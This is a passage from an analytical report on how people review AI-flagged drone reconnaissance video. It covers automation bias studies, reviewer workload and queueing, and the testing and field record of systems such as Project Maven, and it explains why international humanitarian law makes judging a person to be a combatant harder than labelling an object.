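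People changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. The probability of changing an answer on the AI's advice rose and then fell as knowledge and experience of AI increased. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, it was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

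The pattern is plausible, but switching is only a rough sign of bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The advice was also right or wrong at random, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a description of software, not to real differences in accuracy.

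Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including trials with correct advice. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

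The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust and suggest that military education may help. The cadets did use what they were told sensibly, but their education may not be the reason. They took the test three years after the civilians, and AI became much more familiar in that time. They also weren't assigned to military training at random. The cadets were better at the task too, with 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it.

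The paper's other headline figure, that both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, is harder to interpret. The paper says it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, and lists 1,592 for civilians and 516 for cadets. But those counts are close to the totals expected for all the easier rounds with AI, about 1,560 and 524, given that there were five easier rounds and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI. The count may therefore include people who were already right and kept an answer that the software agreed with, which would not be distrust.

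For drone reviewers, the main gap is that neither experiment tested errors of omission. Every participant saw every aircraft.

### Two hours with four simulated drones

Wohleber's experiment is closer to a reviewer's shift. For two hours, 131 university students supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves and sent images to a queue. In the easier task, participants counted green diamonds among other symbols. In the harder one, they checked whether software had marked only enemy tanks, which differed slightly in shape from friendly ones. The software suggested an answer to each task and was right 86.7 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. An image disappeared if the participant didn't deal with it within 20 or 30 seconds. Participants received about one image a minute, along with smaller tasks such as answering messages.

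In the group with the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task was fairly stable for the first 45 minutes, then fell for an hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see on the map that the flights were nearly over. Accuracy dipped less in the group with the more reliable software. Both groups left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, even though they rated their workload as fairly low.

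On the tank task, people accepted too many of the software's suggestions at first and too few by the end. Wohleber had expected them to rely on it more as they tired. Wohleber suggests that checking the software had come to feel like an extra task, which tired people dropped. Automation bias may therefore turn into underuse of the software within one shift, and a short test at the start could miss this. However, the participants were untrained students. The simulation also brought images to them, so the experiment did not cover objects that software never flags.

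*Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which soldiers searched simulated thermal scenes for one person with a rifle among unarmed people. They had no cue, a perfect cue, or one that was off by one, three or five degrees. Cues helped substantially, but position errors reduced the benefit. In the team's 2019 experiment, such errors hardly mattered at close range but slowed soldiers more as distance increased. At one kilometre, an error of one degree is about 17 metres, enough for the cue to point at someone else. The simulated sensor's zoomed view was only 2.7 degrees wide, so a soldier who centred it on a cue that was three degrees off would not see the armed person.

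This experiment tested cued watching, since the soldiers could search the whole scene themselves. Every scene contained exactly one armed person. The experiment is good evidence that cues speed up a search for a target that is present, but it doesn't show whether soldiers keep looking when no cue appears.

### How many drones one person can supervise

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a simple way to estimate fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can handle. The estimate uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

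FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

If a drone can be left alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1, or 10. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need attention one after another and that the person switches between them instantly.

When operators review alerts, the rate of flags determines the neglect time. If the flight in the earlier example lasted an hour, the lower threshold would produce 118 flags an hour, or one about every 30.5 seconds. If each flag takes 30 seconds to review, the neglect time is half a second and the fan-out is 1.02, so one drone takes up 59 minutes of the reviewer's hour. At 25 flags an hour, one arrives every 144 seconds and the fan-out is 4.8. Four drones would then take 50 minutes of each hour, and five would take more than an hour.

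Flags arrive at uneven intervals, so some have to wait even when reviewing them all takes well under the full hour. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to review, queueing theory gives the average wait as (u × t) ÷ [2 × (1 − u)], where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy and t is the time per flag.

| Drones | Flags per drone per hour | Review time per hour | Average wait before review |
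|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 25 | 37.5 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 25 | 50 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 5 | 25 | 62.5 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 1 | 118 | 59 minutes | About 15 minutes in the long run |

Going from three drones to four triples the wait to 75 seconds, although the reviewer still has ten minutes an hour free. In Wohleber's simulation, where images disappeared after 20 or 30 seconds, a reviewer with that delay would miss many of them. Four drones would also send 100 flags an hour, whereas Wohleber's participants began to neglect more images when they received about 60 an hour along with minor tasks. Three drones are safer under these assumptions, but even three leave little room for a flag that takes five minutes to review. A busy reviewer may also understand each scene less well. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving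 Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, cite a simulated combat experiment in which situational awareness fell as mental workload rose.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One proposal is to have the reviewer judge the image before seeing the software's label. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so the results can't show whether the order helps. Indirect support comes from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and check it independently. Judging the image first makes the reviewer do this, and it also makes it possible to record how often the label changes the reviewer's mind. But the reviewer already knows from the flag that the software found something. If the extra step takes ten seconds, four drones producing 25 flags an hour each need 67 minutes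 of review every hour, so the reviewer has to give up a drone.

Inserted test cases, which are images with known answers that supervisors mix into the work, have stronger support. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to correct people's reluctance to report rare targets had failed, but that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback worked. The benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare and people got no feedback. Researchers would still need to test this on drone imagery. Test cases in the queue of flags check only whether reviewers recognise what the software shows them. To check whether reviewers catch targets the software hasn't flagged, supervisors have to put test cases into unflagged footage that people actually review.

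Checking random samples of unflagged footage is the only remedy here that can reveal objects the software missed, but it rarely finds any particular one. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, five sought objects remained among 9,975 rejected candidates. A random sample of 100 candidates has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 95 per cent chance would require a sample of about 4,500. Sampling is more useful over many flights, for noticing that a detector has begun to fail in new terrain. Because nearly all the sampled footage is empty, reviewers face Wolfe's rare-target problem again, which is a good reason to add test cases to the samples.

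The evidence that AI explanations help reviewers is weak, though they are popular with designers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more likely to help if the reviewer can check it against the image, as with the harpoon on the whaling boat.

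To avoid overloading operators, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang changed their display to give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This saves attention, but a detector can be confidently wrong, and operators would then have the least information for checking those mistakes.

Adding a second reviewer may help more than improving the display. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did. The gain depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. Both are likely to misjudge a blurred image, and one who sees the other's answer may simply agree with it. A second review doubles the work, so it makes most sense for flags with serious consequences.

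Limits on workload are easier to justify. Mackworth found that shorter watches and breaks helped, and the rise in unopened images after 45 minutes in Wohleber's simulation is a reason to relieve reviewers before then. A limit on flags per hour needs more care because the system has to do something with the extra flags. Passing them to another reviewer protects both people and results. Raising the threshold until one reviewer can keep up shortens the queue by leaving more objects unflagged, and the reviewer's screen doesn't show that the threshold has changed.

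## How these systems are tested and how they have performed

A reviewer who works from alerts cannot see what the software missed, so testers have to measure the misses beforehand, on scenes whose contents are already known. Armed forces and their suppliers have released many figures about reconnaissance software since 2017, but few measure misses, and the most impressive are counts of strikes, users or staff.

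### What a sound test measures

Testers should report recall and precision separately for each class of object and each set of conditions, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of trucks in desert and 30 per cent in forest. If nine in ten of the test trucks are in desert, the overall recall is 84 per cent, far higher than a unit in a forest should expect.

Measuring performance separately for each class of object and set of conditions takes a lot of data. To measure a recall of about 90 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, testers need roughly 140 different objects in each group. Five classes in four sets of conditions make 20 groups, which together need about 2,800 objects. A hundred frames of one parked truck add little information beyond the first, because a detector that misses the truck in one frame will probably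 miss it in the next.

Testers should also run the detector over ground with no targets, because precision falls sharply when targets are rare. If the detector raises no false alarms in 30 hours of empty video, it could still average as many as one every ten hours.

Testing a detector on unfamiliar terrain requires keeping whole regions out of the training data. Dividing the video at random puts neighbouring frames from the same flight in both the training and test sets, so scenes almost identical to the training data inflate the detector's score.

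Testers also have to check calibration in each kind of terrain. But a calibrated score helps only if reviewers know how to use it. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that US intelligence organisations have little doctrine for handling confidence scores. Pierson formerly directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from maps and imagery.

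Commanders mostly need to know how well the software and the reviewer perform together. If a detector flags 90 of 100 trucks and the reviewer confirms 80 per cent of those, the pair finds 72. If a person watching the same video without software finds 65, the software has added seven trucks, although comparing that person with the detector alone would suggest 25. A fair test therefore compares how people perform on the same footage under continuous watching, cued watching and alert-driven review. It should measure the time from when an object comes into view until a confirmed report reaches the officer, including any wait in the queue. It should also last a full shift, because performance in Wohleber's drone simulation changed after 45 minutes.

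### Why laboratory scores fail to predict field results

A change of background alone can sharply reduce a detector's performance. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against jungle instead of dusty ground. The review doesn't define success, so the percentages are hard to compare with other results, but the size of the drop is good evidence that a score applies only to the place where testers measured it.

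The appearance of objects also changes. According to the same review, Maven's software struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed collection of images can quickly become obsolete as opponents modify and disguise equipment. This matters most for fine distinctions, such as whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90. Someone choosing targets may need that detail, while an analyst may only need to know that the object is a tank.

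Engineers can recover some of the loss by retraining on local images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes US forces doing this early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They found that their software was not adapted to snow or tanks, so they gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain it overnight. A laboratory score can therefore underestimate how well a detector will perform after a few weeks in one place.

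Each retrained version is a new detector, and earlier test results may not apply to it. Pierson complains that approval processes prevent rapid model updates. The complaint is fair, though the approvals exist because an update that improves results in snow may worsen them elsewhere. Testers could address both concerns by keeping a fixed set of labelled footage from several regions and running every new version on it before release.

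Laboratory tests also leave out the equipment around the detector, and an accurate detection has little value if the analyst's screen shows it late or not at all. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, who then commanded US special operations forces, write that fitting Maven's software into existing military systems caused many technical problems during its first deployments. The team found that it needed a new display as well as better algorithms.

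### REBAR: scoring a drone's behaviour in simulation

In *REBAR* (Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness), Diller, Barnes and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a test that covers how a drone behaves as well as what it recognises. DARPA funded the work, and the team includes engineers from Kitware, the firm that led VIRAT's second phase.

REBAR starts from a Pentagon advisory board's 2019 recommendation that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Diller and colleagues divided these five principles into 43 attributes, such as object detection, then into 121 behaviours, and then into 135 "observables" that a computer can check in the records of a simulated flight. One observable might be whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

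Each observable has a difficulty rating from 0 to 100 that depends on the simulated conditions. In the team's example for classifying vehicles, the testers rate the time of day, rain, fog and altitude separately, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty. If the fog rates 90 but the lack of rain rates 10, the difficulty is 10. This prevents a drone from earning a high score by performing well in one bad condition, but it also means that a failure in thick fog can count as a failure at an "easy" level.

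To pass this observable, the drone must detect the vehicle in at least half the frames that contain it, with a confidence score of at least 0.35. A pass earns the difficulty rating, adjusted slightly for how far the result was from the pass mark. The score for a group of observables is the lowest score among those the drone passed. REBAR separately reports the share of observables passed as "confidence", which is unrelated to a classifier's confidence score.

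| | Observables passed | Score | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Difficulties 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Difficulties 50 and 80; failed 30 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

In this example from the paper, failing the easiest observable raises the score from 30 to 50. Diller and colleagues chose the method to keep successes and failures separate. It works if readers look at both numbers, but a buyer who saw only the score could prefer the worse drone.

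Diller and colleagues tested REBAR on a simulated quadrotor that searched an area for assets such as a mobile radar and reported them. They ran 215 configurations, for which the paper lists four settings: the direction of approach, the degree of concealment, and the density and nearness of civilians. The drone classified military objects and civilians well and usually completed its mission. But it had a low pass rate for not marking targets near bystanders, even in low-difficulty configurations. The researchers conclude that the drone should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

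An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this weakness, because the drone could label a bystander correctly and then ignore the label. That is a strong reason to test behaviour separately. The result is much weaker evidence about military drones in general, since the team tested only a simple search program it had written itself.

Much of the "ethical difficulty" in REBAR is ordinary difficulty in seeing, caused by things like rain or a cluttered scene. Users can alter the difficulty tables, so REBAR scores for two drones are comparable only if the testers used the same tables. The settings listed for the experiment do not include weather or terrain, and no human reviewer took part. Diller and colleagues add that a simulation cannot measure whether a physical kill switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering.

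### Project Maven's first trials

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because much of its drone video went unwatched. Shultz and Clarke recount that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched footage from small drones on a 2016 visit to Baghdad and asked who was analysing it, but nobody was. Allen (2017) explains that outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem where data was plentiful, no lives were at stake and occasional failures were tolerable. Counting cars and people in video seemed to fit. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets.

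Special operations analysts had the software by the end of that year. It drew boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in live video from ScanEagle, a small drone, and a second program placed the objects on a map. This was cued watching, and analysts could correct wrong labels.

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which quotes only one official, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project. Later accounts are less flattering, including the essay by Shultz and Clarke and *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which summarizes Manson's findings. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a short summary of Bloomberg reporting, compares the software with people in tests involving the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

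| Source | Result | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | About 60%, rising to about 80% in just over a week | People, cars and types of building identified correctly in ScanEagle video |
| Modern War Institute | Around 50% | "Accuracy of detections" in the first deployments |
| Kraus | Below 50% | Early detections that were correct |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Software about 60%, human analysts 84% | "Objects" identified in tests |

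The 80 per cent figure is the share of the software's detections that were correct, not the share of objects in the video that it found. If the software drew 100 boxes and 80 were right, the video could have contained 80 objects, all of which it found, or 400, of which it found only a fifth. The published accounts do not report how many objects it missed, how many hours of video the figure covers, or how it performed on people compared with buildings.

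The early figures need not contradict one another. The software may have correctly labelled 80 per cent of the real objects it found while also drawing many boxes around nothing of interest. The settings may also have differed, since Government Executive places the trial in the Middle East and Kraus places the first use in Somalia. Still, the lower figures deserve considerable weight because Clarke, who led the command that tried the software, supported the project and had little reason to understate how well it worked.

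Shanahan said that the trial area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as animals that the video lacked. The team updated the software six times in about eight days, and those updates probably explain much of the rise from 60 to 80 per cent. The team did not say whether it scored each update on new footage, which makes the rise weaker evidence.

Users' reactions were mixed. Kraus writes that the operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This single case shows that the software can find people whom screeners miss, but not how often it does.

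The scores of 84 per cent for trained analysts and 60 per cent for the software suggest that the analysts recognised objects better at the time. The account is second-hand and gives no details of the pictures or the time allowed. It also doesn't report how the analysts would have done with the software's help, which is the result most relevant to a reviewer's work.

### Maven after its move to NGA

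In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven between its Chief Digital and AI Office and NGA, which took over the imagery work and the object-detection models. NGA dates its takeover to January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the ways Maven has helped military commands. It is unclear whether the models have reached that standard or are still being improved to reach it, and NGA gives no figures. NGA has announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models for robustness and reliability. Results from that scheme by class, terrain and sensor would answer many of the open questions.

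The Maven Smart System is a software platform built mainly by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform combines Maven's detections with many other sources on one map and lets people check the software's labels. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources of data. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the platform would become a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, and ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of it. In November the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

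The platform has spread quickly. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard plans to use it too (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). This growth shows that commanders want the platform, but many may want it for reasons unrelated to drone video, such as logistics and budgeting, which it now supports (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

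The most striking performance figures measure output:

- Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to pass Ukraine as many as 267 "points of interest" in a day.
- According to Terrill, defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.
- CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* credits the platform with helping the 18th Airborne Corps match the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

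If the figures are right, these are large gains in speed and staffing. The figures do not measure how many detections were correct or what the software missed. A team that handles ten times as many objects at the same error rate will make ten times as many mistakes. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

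Outsiders have little chance of checking how well these systems perform. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Pierson argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions are the main obstacle to its use, with analysts still scanning imagery by hand. Institutional habits surely play a part, but without published miss rates, analysts may also keep scanning out of caution.

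Maven's software has also had trouble on board drones. The reporter Manson says that engineers used a large amount of data from the region to adapt it to recognise Chinese warships, and that it sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. The effort fell short partly because each type of drone needed its own integration and the algorithms arrived late. Manson's account summarises a secret programme, and no more precise success rate is public.

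### Other systems, by how people supervise them

#### Cued watching: Ukrainian reconnaissance crews

A project leader at TAF Industries, which makes the Babka reconnaissance drone, told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that crews mostly analyse the video live. Many have flown over the same sector for months, and their main task is to spot changes since the previous flight, such as fresh tracks or newly dug trenches. The software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or concealed positions, as a backup for tired operators.

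Human analysts at command posts provide a second backup. They receive the same video, and if an operator who is relying on cues misses something, they can review the recording and compare it with other intelligence.

This division of work seems sensible. A detector that examines one picture at a time may not flag a new trench as unusual, while someone who knows the sector will notice it. At night the crews rely on thermal cameras, so the software and the crew may be useful in different ways than in daylight. However, the evidence is a developer's description of its own field. It doesn't count the objects found or the false alarms. It also doesn't compare operators' misses with and without the highlights, which would be the best measure of whether the backup works.

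#### From continuous watching to cues: the US Army

The Army's aided target recognition software is meant to mark possible threats for soldiers who now search small drones' video by eye. At an earlier exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 5, forward observers used it to search beyond their line of sight. According to the U.S. Army's account, squad leader Sergeant Brian Ward praised how it circled people and tracked them as they moved. This suggests that soldiers still watched the video, with the software marking where to look.

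In October 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the Army had tested the software with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it to new missions. The Army trains it on images from varied environments to find hidden or camouflaged objects in poor conditions. A live flight test is planned at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona after engineers combine the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones.

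All this information comes from the Army, and ExecutiveGov gives no recall, precision or false-alarm rate. Soldiers' comments are good evidence about whether a display is usable, but not about the targets the system misses. Yuma is desert, so a good result there would need repeating in woodland and towns.

Better cameras may help as much as better software. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* (2026) describes a compact telescope for small drones. Its engineer says the telescope performs better at long range than current equipment when paired with the recognition software. That is plausible, but testers would have to try the old and new cameras with the same software to find out how much each part contributes.

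#### Alert-driven review: Maven in the US Army's V Corps

*The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes V Corps using the Maven Smart System to flag vehicles and equipment in thousands of hours of surveillance video, which spares analysts hours of scanning. If nobody scans the rest of the video, a detector needs higher recall than it did in the ScanEagle trial to perform equally well.

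The reviewers' training matters for the same reason. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that Army instructors are developing a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who operate the platform. Eight hours may be enough to learn the controls, and a test with inserted errors at the end of the course would show whether soldiers had also learned when to doubt a flag.

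#### Alert-driven review at sea: Task Force 59

The US Navy's Fifth Fleet set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring unmanned vessels and AI into its patrols. Small vessels with cameras and radar monitor busy waters for long periods, and software alerts people ashore to ships that look or behave unusually. The Navy does not appear to have published a recall or false-alarm rate for these alerts.

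Such figures would be harder to produce than those for a truck detector, because testers can usually agree on whether a picture contains a truck but may disagree about whether a tanker that slows down at night is unusual. The Navy could send its own ships through the area to behave in agreed ways, such as switching off their identification signals or meeting another vessel, and count how many caused an alert. It would learn the software's recall for those behaviours, but not for ones the testers hadn't thought of.

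## Why labelling an object differs from judging a person to be a combatant

People looking at the same pictures can agree on where the trucks are, which gives testers the correct answers they need to score a truck detector. Testers cannot get correct answers for "combatant" this way, because a status judgement, the conclusion that forces may lawfully attack a person or object, often depends on facts that no picture contains. Two men with the same clothes and the same type of rifle can have opposite legal status, and a sharper picture of either man might not settle which status he has.

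### What the law of distinction requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mostly covers wars between states. Article 48 requires each side to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept the basic duty of distinction as customary law, which binds every state.

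Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups. In case of doubt, the attacker has to treat the person as a civilian. A classifier that gave a man 55 per cent for "combatant" and 45 per cent for "civilian" would output "combatant", but a commander with no better evidence would have to treat him as a civilian.

Soldiers in regular armies are easier to identify as combatants because they normally wear uniform. Article 44 of Additional Protocol I obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Where the nature of the fighting prevents this, they must at least carry their weapons openly. Video of a uniformed infantry company advancing therefore provides most of the evidence that its members are combatants.

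Appearance can still mislead. Medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means in enemy hands, clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or too badly wounded or sick to mount a defence. The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is out of the fight, and it ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Article 42 protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress but not airborne troops, and the two could look the same in a single frame.

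Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

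### When a civilian loses protection

Reconnaissance drones often watch wars between a state and an armed group whose members wear no uniform. The law for these wars does not refer explicitly to combatants. A casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that this is mainly because states don't want to give anyone a right to fight them. In these wars, asking whether someone is a combatant usually means asking whether he has lost the protection from attack that civilians have.

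Under article 51, civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines the phrase. The best-known attempt is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which followed five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts. It is not binding, and the ICRC says that it does not necessarily reflect the experts' majority view. It sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

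- The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, directly causes that harm.
- Its specific purpose is to support one side in the conflict to the detriment of another.

The third condition excludes a villager who shoots at marauding soldiers in self-defence. The second separates acts that may both appear on aerial video as people lifting crates. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack is direct participation, even if the attack is a day away, but moving bombs from a factory to a store for unspecified later use is not.

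Civilians regain protection from attack each time they stop participating in hostilities, which lawyers call the "revolving door". Participation includes the journey back from an attack, but it ends once the person has, for example, hidden the weapon and returned to other activities. Therefore, if an operator sees a flag ten minutes after the system recorded a man firing a weapon, forces may no longer be allowed to attack him.

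Under the ICRC's guidance, members of an armed group lose protection for as long as they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in fighting. The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests of membership because they invite error and abuse. It accepts uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons and repeated participation in fighting as possible evidence.

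Military lawyers have criticised this as lopsided. A state may not attack an armed group's full-time cook, but the group's fighters may attack the state's army cooks, because regular soldiers are not civilians whatever their job. Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, argued in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) that membership of an armed group should cover support roles, as it does in a regular army. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon also does not accept significant parts of the guidance as customary law. The objection is fair as a point about equal treatment, but a wider definition of membership would bring in many people whose ties to the group are hard to verify. Joining a regular army is usually a formal act that leaves a record, while an armed group rarely keeps a list that its enemy can consult.

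Israel's High Court took a different approach in 2006, according to Melzer (2009), the ICRC adviser who wrote the guidance. The court ruled that independent Palestinian armed groups in occupied territory consist of civilians, but that someone who has made such a group their "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts loses protection throughout the chain, because each rest between acts is preparation for the next one.

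These disagreements affect what evidence an analyst needs. Under the ICRC's approach, the analyst has to show that a man fights for the group or has a combat role in it, while the wider definition may only require showing that he belongs to it. Membership is easier to infer from phone records and contacts than a combat role is, so the wider definition also makes the judgement easier to automate.

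### From "a person is there" to "may be attacked now"

A decision to attack an armed man rests on several claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a camera can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A person is there | Shape, heat or movement | Usually enough |
| The person holds a rifle | A detailed view of the object | Enough at close range and a good angle |
| The rifle is for fighting | What the person does with it, and local knowledge | Something, if the person opens fire |
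| The person belongs to an armed group | Uniform or insignia; otherwise intercepted messages, informants or records | A uniform, if there is one |
| The person has a combat role, or is taking a direct part now | Repeated conduct, or the aim of a particular act | Some conduct, rarely the aim |
| The person is not surrendering or incapacitated | A current, close view | Some gestures and injuries |
| Forces may attack now | All of the above, plus expected civilian harm, military advantage and precautions | Visible bystanders, but not people indoors |

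The second claim is already difficult to establish. A rifle is about a metre long and five centimetres wide, so at the 20 to 30 centimetres per pixel of DARPA's typical drone video, it would be three to five pixels long and at most a quarter of a pixel wide. A spade would be about the same size. A better camera can solve this problem, but for the claims that follow, the difficulty is increasingly a lack of other evidence.

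Suppose that 1,000 men in a valley carry rifles, of whom 50 are fighters and the rest are herders, guards and policemen. A perfect rifle detector would flag all 1,000, and every label would be correct, but only 5 per cent of the flagged men would be fighters. Adding a second sign helps only partly. If 60 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the others travel at night, a search for armed night travellers would find 30 fighters and 95 other men. Even with perfect sensing, only 24 per cent of the men found would be fighters, and the search would miss the 20 fighters who do not travel at night.

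A system can also mistake someone who may lawfully be attacked for a protected civilian. In an example from the ICRC, an unarmed civilian sits in a restaurant and uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. That person would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, though a camera would show someone making a call. In another example, an insurgent commander who puts aside weapons and uniform to visit relatives does not become a civilian.

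A state can change a person's status by an administrative decision. If it incorporates an armed police unit into its armed forces, the officers stop being civilians. Additional Protocol I requires the state to notify the other side, but the officers' uniforms may not change.

How sure an attacker must be depends on the circumstances. The ICRC writes that the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and must reflect the certainty reasonably achievable at the time. The attacker has to consider the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacking force or to protected people. A classifier's threshold is a poor substitute for this judgement because it stays the same however much time the reviewer has. If the reviewer has two days, for example, feasible precautions may include another flight or a check with someone on the ground.

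### Children near a military camp

The camp scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB shows that a label can be correct without establishing whether a person is a combatant. The wide-area software displays competing scores for "playing", "running" and "digging" until close-up cameras show that the group is children at play. The software then recommends that the local police escort them away.

It was right to display the scores, because a single label would have hidden the uncertainty. But even a correct label of "digging" would not have established anyone's status, since a person digging could be burying a mine for an armed group, which is taking a direct part in hostilities, or clearing an irrigation ditch, which is not. The close-up was decisive because it showed the children playing. If it had shown adults digging, the officer would still have needed to know what they were putting in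 the ground and for whom.

The armed people in the approaching truck are harder to judge. The software detects weapons and a course towards the camp, raises the threat level and recommends stronger countermeasures. These are reasonable grounds to alert the guards, who could warn the truck or block the road. They do not establish that the passengers belong to the enemy, because a police patrol or a village militia might look identical. Judging someone's status requires considering who they are and what they are doing now, as well as the threat assessment's forecast of what they may do.

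### "Military vessel" is a status judgement too

Many object labels, such as "military vessel" and "building in military use", already include a conclusion about status, which is a valid objection to separating objects from people. Under Article 52, an object's use or purpose, as well as its nature, can make it a military objective, and a camera rarely shows use or purpose in full. A fishing boat that lays mines is a military objective because of its use, although it still looks like a fishing boat.

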